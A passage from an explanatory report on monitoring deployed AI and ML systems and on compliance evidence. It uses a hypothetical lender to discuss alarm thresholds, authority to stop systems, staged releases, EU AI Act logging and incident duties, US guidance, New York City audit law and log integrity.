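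Stricter limits reduce false alarms but delay detection. The table below assumes a fault that moves one metric by two standard deviations, which for the daily approval rate means about 20 wrong refusals a day. It also assumes that daily values are independent and follow a bell curve.

| When a metric raises an alarm | False alarms in 30 days, all 40 metrics | Average days to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
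| One day beyond the 1% limit | 12 | 2.7 |
| One day beyond the 0.1% limit | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Two days running beyond the 5% limit | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Moving from the 1% limit to the 0.1% limit removes about 11 false alarms a month but leads to about 90 more wrong refusals each time such a fault occurs. Requiring a breach on two consecutive days is a reasonable compromise for a gradual problem, but it cannot raise an alarm on the first day, however bad that day is.

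The lender can keep the 1% limit for the four metrics that matter most and use 0.1% for the other 36. It would then get about 2.3 false alarms a month and still detect the most harmful faults quickly. It can also group alarms that probably share a cause. A check on blank incomes, for example, would have gone off together with the approval-rate alarm, and without grouping, two engineers might have investigated the same fault separately.

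Staff are likely to ignore frequent alarms, though most of the evidence is anecdotal. Shankar and Garcia's interviewees described being "bombed" with alerts and silencing them. One said that engineers typically ignore most alerts and estimated that about 90% need no immediate action, though an alert that can wait isn't necessarily false. Only one of the 136 studies reviewed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) included preventing alert fatigue among its goals.

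Some experienced engineers told Shankar and Garcia that they would rather sort through all the alerts than reduce the number, because even a false alert can reveal something about the system. This works for people who know the usual patterns, but new staff at one company found their first two on-call shifts so bewildering that new hires there now start by shadowing a colleague.

The same company was working on a model that would decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on each type before. If tired engineers had wrongly ignored one type of alert for months, the model would learn to hide it. The lender could guard against this by having someone investigate a few hidden alerts each month.

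### Who may stop the system

Suppose an alarm at 2 a.m. on a Saturday shows that the assistant is promising loans in 2% of conversations. At 300 conversations an hour, the assistant would make about 330 more promises if the engineer on call waited until 9 a.m. on Monday for a manager's permission to switch it off. The lender therefore has to decide in advance whether the engineer may do so without asking.

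It makes sense to require less authority to stop a system than to restart it, because a mistaken restart exposes every customer to the fault again, while a mistaken stop leaves some customers with fixed answers for a few hours. The engineer could be allowed to switch to the fixed answers, and the head of customer service could decide when the assistant returns. Changing the credit model's cut-off changes the lender's policy on risk, so that decision belongs to the head of credit risk, who needs a deputy for holidays.

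Many organisations haven't settled such questions. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills were the second most common problem in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, appearing in 30 of the 94 sources. In a 2024 survey of US hospitals, 74% of those using predictive AI said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. Having several reviewers may catch more errors, but each may assume that another will act.

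Software can respond faster than any of them. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) present a system that checks an AI agent's actions for incidents, guides the agent in containing and repairing the damage, and then writes a guardrail rule to prevent a repeat. They tested it on three types of agent and found that rules written by a language model could come close to those written by developers.

Speed is valuable if an agent is deleting files, but the agent that caused the damage also carries out the repair, and a rule based on one incident may block a lot of harmless work. Naveed and colleagues recommend a more gradual approach, in which software first only suggests a response, then acts with a person's approval, and acts alone only after its responses have proved correct. The lender could make an exception for actions that are easy to undo, such as holding back a refusal letter for a day.

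Assigning authority is harder when the fault may lie with the provider. Neither the lender nor the provider can easily find the cause alone, because the lender has the customers' conversations, the complaints and its own prompt, while the provider knows whether it changed the model or its servers and whether other customers have the same problem. Practitioners at NIST's workshops complained of poor information sharing about data, model components and incidents, and Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring as an open question.

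A contract can settle some of this in advance by requiring the provider to name a contact who answers at weekends, give notice of changes and keep the previous model version available for a few months. It should also specify what the lender may send the provider, since the most useful evidence is often a conversation full of personal details. Legal deadlines for reporting a serious incident may pass before the two companies agree on its cause. The lender should therefore be able to switch the assistant off without the provider's help or consent.

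### Releasing changes in stages

A staged release limits how many people a bad change can affect. Shankar and Garcia found that organisations, especially those with many customers, used between one and four stages. In a shadow stage, the new version processes real requests but nobody uses its outputs. In a canary stage, a small share of users get the new version. Engineers review the results and decide whether to move to the next stage, even at companies where retraining is automatic.

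Suppose the lender gives a new version of the assistant to 5% of customers for a week, or 2,500 conversations. If the version makes improper promises in 1% of conversations instead of 0.2%, reviewers who read every conversation will find about 25 instead of 5. They can then withdraw the version after about 20 extra improper promises, instead of the 400 that a full release would have caused. But if the rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%, they will find seven or eight instead of five, which could easily be chance, so a small stage gives poor protection against small faults.

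The credit model's labels arrive too late for a canary stage, so a shadow stage is more useful. If the old and new models disagree on 3% of applications, loan officers get 60 cases a week to read and can check whether the new model's decisions make sense before they affect anyone.

The lender can roll back only if it has kept everything the old version needs, including its prompt, thresholds, rules and input format. If it rolled back to a model that expects the old field name for income, the new app would cause Monday's fault again.

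### Changes approved in advance

In the US, a medical device manufacturer often needs to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device, which could delay the repair of a model whose accuracy is falling. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance, so that the response is agreed before the manufacturer needs it.

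The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024. Vecchione, writing about the earlier version in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says that a plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new application.

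For example, the maker of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it every year on data from recent patients, keep the same inputs, and release the new version only if it detects at least 85% of cases in a fixed test set. If the model's calibration worsened, the maker could retrain it under the plan. A version that also predicted kidney failure would be a different product and would need a new application.

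This is a sensible way to avoid choosing between leaving a faulty model in use and changing it without review. But a plan covers only the changes somebody thought of. It also belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital that discovers the decline can stop using the model or report the problem, but it can't retrain the model under the plan. The lender could adopt a similar rule now, sending applications with blank incomes to loan officers whenever such applications exceed 2% of the day's total.

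### What organisations report doing

The best figures on local checks come from a national survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 2023 (58% response rate) and from April to September 2024 (51%). The percentages below refer to hospitals that used predictive AI, 1,587 of them in the 2024 sample.

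| Check | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that these checks use data from the hospital or its health system, so a vendor's test results don't count. The increase in thorough checking within a year is encouraging.

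The last column is less so. Hardly any hospitals said they checked none of their models, but at about one in five, the person answering didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, a failed check may not reach anyone who can act on it.

The true rates are probably somewhat lower than the table suggests, because hospitals reported on themselves and half of those invited didn't answer. Chang and colleagues weighted the results for size, ownership and similar characteristics, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little to report.

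The figures also predate a large increase in hospitals' use of generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Their survey had a 55% response rate, and their analysis covers adoption, suppliers and uses. A hospital that tests its sepsis model carefully may have no comparable test for software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients.

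Evidence from other industries is weaker. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, and 77% said they monitored their systems. Finding and fixing a problem took less than a day for 16% of participants, one or two days for 44%, and three days to more than a week for about 40%. At the lender, five days with the faulty app would have meant about 140 wrong refusals. The researchers recruited participants through adverts, direct messages and a paid survey platform, so there is no response rate, and more than a third lived in Pakistan. The results may therefore not represent any industry as a whole.

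Research on monitoring has concentrated on detection. A 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues covered 100 formal studies and 36 practitioner sources, and excluded language models. It found 45 studies that aimed to detect falling performance, 12 that aimed to diagnose problems and 8 that aimed to ensure fairness. The review left out studies about adapting systems to fix problems, so it doesn't measure how much research exists on remedies.

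Their 2026 review, which includes language models, examined how well developers had tested their tools. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, and most of those were vendors' websites. Only nine had evaluated monitoring in a live system. A company choosing a product should therefore ask for its false alarm rate and detection delay at a customer with similar traffic, and run it beside the existing alarms for a month before relying on it.

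## Monitoring data as evidence of compliance

The lender's engineers can learn from their record of the faulty mobile app, and a supervisor could use the same record to check whether the lender follows its own rules. The EU's AI Act makes keeping this kind of evidence a legal duty for some systems, while most other texts on the subject only recommend it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for assessing whether people can repay a loan, so the lender's credit model is high-risk. Under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a company that develops a system for its own use is a provider, so the lender has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. The assistant is probably not high-risk as long as it only answers questions and doesn't assess applicants.

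Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also include a written monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. An authority that examines the documentation can therefore ask for the results the plan should have produced.

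The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't expressly require a lender using credit scoring to log the cut-off in force when it refused someone.

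The text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is too short to check the credit model's accuracy. To compare predicted and actual defaults for a quarter's loans a year after approval, the lender needs to keep the earliest scores for about 15 months.

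Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and give the people who oversee it enough training and authority. Deployers that have reason to believe the system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks and similar institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

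The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A model that unlawfully refused people because of their ethnicity would therefore probably qualify, but the blank income fields probably would not.

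The incident rules can conflict with repairing a fault quickly. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It isn't clear whether this covers an emergency rollback, so the lender should save a copy of the model, settings and logs before it changes anything, and contact the authorities the same day.

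The time limits also depend on when the company notices the incident. A lender that compares approval rates once a quarter may take three months to find a problem, and one that never compares them may not find it at all. Without a separate duty to monitor, the incident rule would favour companies that measure nothing.

### New dates and old systems

The European Union postponed the main high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

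| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, log retention and deployers' duties for listed uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Full compliance for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

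Articles 72 and 73 of the Act are not postponed. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. The earlier date probably makes little practical difference. Every credit model in use today predates the Chapter III date, and the amended Act covers such high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly from that date on.

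The lender's present credit model may stay exempt from the high-risk duties indefinitely if the lender never significantly changes its design. That gives the lender a reason to leave the model alone, even if its accuracy is falling. The amended text doesn't specify whether yearly retraining on new data counts as a significant design change, and the lender probably needs legal advice on this point most.

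The original Act provided for a binding template for monitoring plans, but the EU replaced it with a voluntary one so that companies could fit the plan to their own organisation. This is reasonable, but supervisors will find it harder to compare lenders whose plans have different formats. The voluntary template is also due only three months before the credit-scoring rules apply, so the lender will have to design most of its monitoring without it.

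Guidance on serious incidents is late too. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, after the original deadline, and had not issued the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* covered the July amendments. At that point, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified a contact point without reservations. In many other countries, it wasn't yet clear who would examine a company's logs.

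### Which other texts are binding

For 15 years, American banks organised their checks on models around guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened, and ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change. Both would suit the lender's credit model.

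But the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the lender would have at most about €3 billion in loans outstanding if its 62,000 loans a year averaged €10,000 and ran for five years.

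The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew several older documents at the same time. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these include its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance excludes.

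US federal agencies have firmer rules for their own systems. Rao and colleagues point to the continuous monitoring requirements in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, roughly systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless the agency grants a waiver. A federal agency that scored loan applications would probably have to follow the memorandum, but a private lender would not.

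ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is voluntary, although a customer can require it by contract. The standard covers processes, so a certificate can show that the lender has a way to set and review limits, but not that last quarter's approval gap was below 5 percentage points.

Standards for the logs are still in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities and an information model for recording events. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical foundation and a European standard connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU officially recognises the European standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching duties, even though the standard is voluntary. CEN-CENELEC's entry for the European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, gives a publication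 date of May 2027.

*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, systems would create log entries during normal operation, during automated monitoring and when a person intervenes. The listed contents mostly concern errors, including codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery. They are better suited to recording a scoring service's crash than an assistant's promise of a loan. The promise produces no error code, so a guardrail or a reviewer would have to create the entry.

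| Text | Binding? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on providers and deployers | Main high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | No | Replaced the 2011 text in April 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, on federal agencies | Issued in April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | No | Final draft in June 2026 |
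| prEN 18229-1 | No, but would give a presumption of compliance once recognised | Draft |

### Statements that a measurement can disprove

The lender can connect its documents to its monitoring by giving each statement a measurement and deciding in advance what result would disprove it.

| Statement in the document | Measurement behind it | Who holds the data | Renewed | What would prove it false |
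|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the default rate to within 1 percentage point | Predicted and actual defaults for one quarter's loans | Credit risk has the scores, accounts has the repayments | Quarterly, a year after approval | A difference above 1 point by more than chance explains |
| Approval rates differ by at most 5 points between age groups | Approval rates by age | Compliance | Quarterly | A gap above 5 points |
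| The assistant promises loans in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3,000 random conversations that people have read | Customer service | Every four weeks | Seven or more promises in the sample |
| Every reply goes through the output check | Verdicts compared with replies, and hourly test messages | Engineering | Daily | A missing verdict, or a test message that gets through |
| Loan officers correct the model's mistakes | Planted cases with known errors | Credit department | Monthly | Officers accept most of the planted errors |
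| The rented model has not changed | Replies to fixed prompts | The lender has the replies, the provider has the settings | Weekly | Replies that differ more than usual |

The third row needs a higher limit than the alarm described earlier, which went off at more than three promises. If the assistant promises loans in exactly 1 of 1,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 will contain more than three promises about 35% of the time. That rate is acceptable for an alarm that starts an investigation, but too high to show that the document is wrong. Seven or more promises would occur only about 3% of the time. To support the statement with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to find no promises. The lender should report any result from one to six as inconclusive.

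The last statement is stronger than the measurement supports. Unchanged replies don't prove that the model is unchanged, and only the provider has the model's settings. The lender can truthfully write that its tests detected no change.

### Documents without measurements in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates, or scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity.

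For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These low numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies.

If 10% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 audit reports would mean that nearly half of those employers published one. If 80% did, the share would be about 6%. A missing report could mean that the employer uses no such tool, or that it has an unflattering audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call a missing report "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is in breach or exempt.

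Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

The city's own checks were not much help. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the agency had found one. They called the cases "potential" for the same reason that troubled the researchers. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the agency.

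Even a published audit may not describe the employer's own decisions, because an employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data. If its applicants differ from theirs, its selection rates may differ too.

A simple partial remedy is to require a record from companies that claim an exemption. In the EU, a provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk class even though its use is on the high-risk list must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask for the assessment. This gives supervisors something to check, but it doesn't help when a company fails to notice that it is using AI at all.

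### Measurements without a stated standard

New York's law also illustrates the opposite failure, because it requires an audit of selection rates but sets no limit on the difference between groups. If an audit finds that a tool selects women half as often as men, the employer can publish the result, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws may apply.

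The AI Act has a similar gap, but providers have to fill it themselves. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the provider declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The American bank guidance likewise refers to thresholds that each bank sets. If the lender's logs show an 8-point difference in approval rates, the lender has breached its policy if its declared limit is 5 points and complied if the limit is 10. If it has declared no limit, the logs can't establish either.

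A supervisor should therefore ask whether the lender met the limit, and also when and why the lender set it. Meeting a limit set in advance still proves little if the limit is so generous that the lender could never exceed it.

### When a log counts as evidence

An incomplete log is weak evidence of compliance, because even a few missing records can hide a problem. Suppose a model approves 108 of 200 minority applicants in a week (54%) and 62% of majority applicants. If 20 refusals of minority applicants are missing from the log, it shows 108 approvals among 180 applicants (60%). The apparent gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 2, although only 1% of the week's 2,000 records are missing.

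To test whether the log is missing records, an auditor can draw applications from a source outside it, such as the lender's incoming mail, and look for each one in the log. If 2% of records are missing at random, checking 150 applications gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record. Payment records would be a poor source because they contain only approved loans.

Companies often can't show that their records are complete. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover their AI systems. To help check its own records, the lender could pick a refused application from 14 months ago and see whether someone can find its score, model version and cut-off.

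Records also need protection against later changes. One method is to store a hash of the previous entry with each log entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash. The lender can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, so that a forger would have to alter the auditor's copy as well.

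A hash can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, so an intact hash chain would still have contained the mobile app's false zero incomes.

The record must also link the event to the rule in force that day. Otherwise an auditor may judge a March decision by a limit that the lender adopted in June. Koch's method and Policy Cards both provide a starting point for making this link.

Even a complete log of system events can miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log may show that a loan officer confirmed a refusal, but not that the officer spent four seconds on it. Similarly, IAPP points out that organisational charts don't prove oversight. Better evidence would include the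 reviewer's name and authority, the event that triggers a review and a record of what happened.

Finally, someone other than the lender must be able to examine the records. Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority can request the documentation from the provider or deployer. The underlying records are more useful than a summary because, in the example with 20 missing refusals, the summary would be arithmetically correct despite the omission.

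### Traccia's evidence packages

*Traccia* describes software that attempts to produce compliance records directly from telemetry. Its worked example is an AI assistant that recommends whether to approve loans. When the application starts, its developers register the assistant and declare it high-risk. One guardrail blocks attempts to manipulate the model, and another removes personal details such as email addresses. The software then records the model's name, the delay and the number of tokens, and it hashes the input and output.

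A person reviews the trace and records a decision with comments. The platform combines these reviews with incident reports, policies and run histories in an evidence package, a single file with its own hash. It also labels records with articles of the AI Act, so a reviewer looking for evidence of human oversight can find the relevant approvals.

The platform's search for missing guardrails may be its most useful feature. After a request finishes, the software works out whether the application called a model or used tools, and reports any of these steps that lacked a safety check. This could reveal a forgotten check that a count of blocked replies would miss. But the software recognises guardrails mainly from developers' labels, signals from the model provider and keywords in error messages, so it could accept a correctly labelled check that never blocks anything.

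The paper overstates what its compliance records prove. It describes the compliance record as tamperproof, but a hash protects a file only if somebody else holds a copy of the hash. A label that links an approval to the article on human oversight doesn't show that the reviewer understood the case. The platform also keeps governance records but deletes raw traces after a period set by the customer's billing plan. If that period is shorter than the law requires, the customer could have an evidence package without the logs needed to support it.

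The evaluation consists of the worked example and a feature comparison with eight other platforms. The Algen.AI staff who present Traccia made the comparison, and in it Traccia is the only product that generates evidence for the AI Act from telemetry. The comparison doesn't test how many missing guardrails the software finds, how many records it loses or whether an auditor would accept its evidence packages. The worked example shows that software can assemble such a package, but the evaluation doesn't test whether the package would help a supervisor detect a breach.

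### Do documentation duties improve systems?

The case against documentation duties is strongest for small companies. If the lender has one data scientist, a week spent describing the credit model takes a week away from checking it. The EU acknowledged in its July amendments that late standards and unprepared authorities had made the burden heavier than expected. It extended simplified documentation to companies with up to about 750 employees. White & Case nevertheless expects the longer deadlines to give businesses more time without materially reducing the work.

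Critics can also point to New York, where an employer can publish an audit without changing anything. *Traccia* itself criticizes compliance for often being driven by documents rather than evidence. A company under time pressure may well choose the document, because writing a page that says the assistant rarely promises loans takes an hour, while reading 3,000 conversations takes 150 hours.

Those figures also support a reply to the critics. Most of the work behind an honest statement is the measurement, which the lender needs anyway to find out whether customers are getting false promises. Writing up the result adds very little. The Federal Reserve's guidance gives practical reasons for keeping records, such as continuity and the tracking of recommendations, responses and exceptions. The lender has already benefited from keeping them, since the engineer used its dated list of changes to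 find the faulty app.

None of this proves that documentation duties make systems better. The New York studies counted documents, whereas a convincing test would compare error rates or unfair refusals at similar companies with and without such duties. Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to require fewer documents and to require companies to support each important statement with a measurement. Instead of a ten-page description of its commitment to fairness, the lender could publish its quarterly approval gap, its limit for that gap and the date it set that limit.
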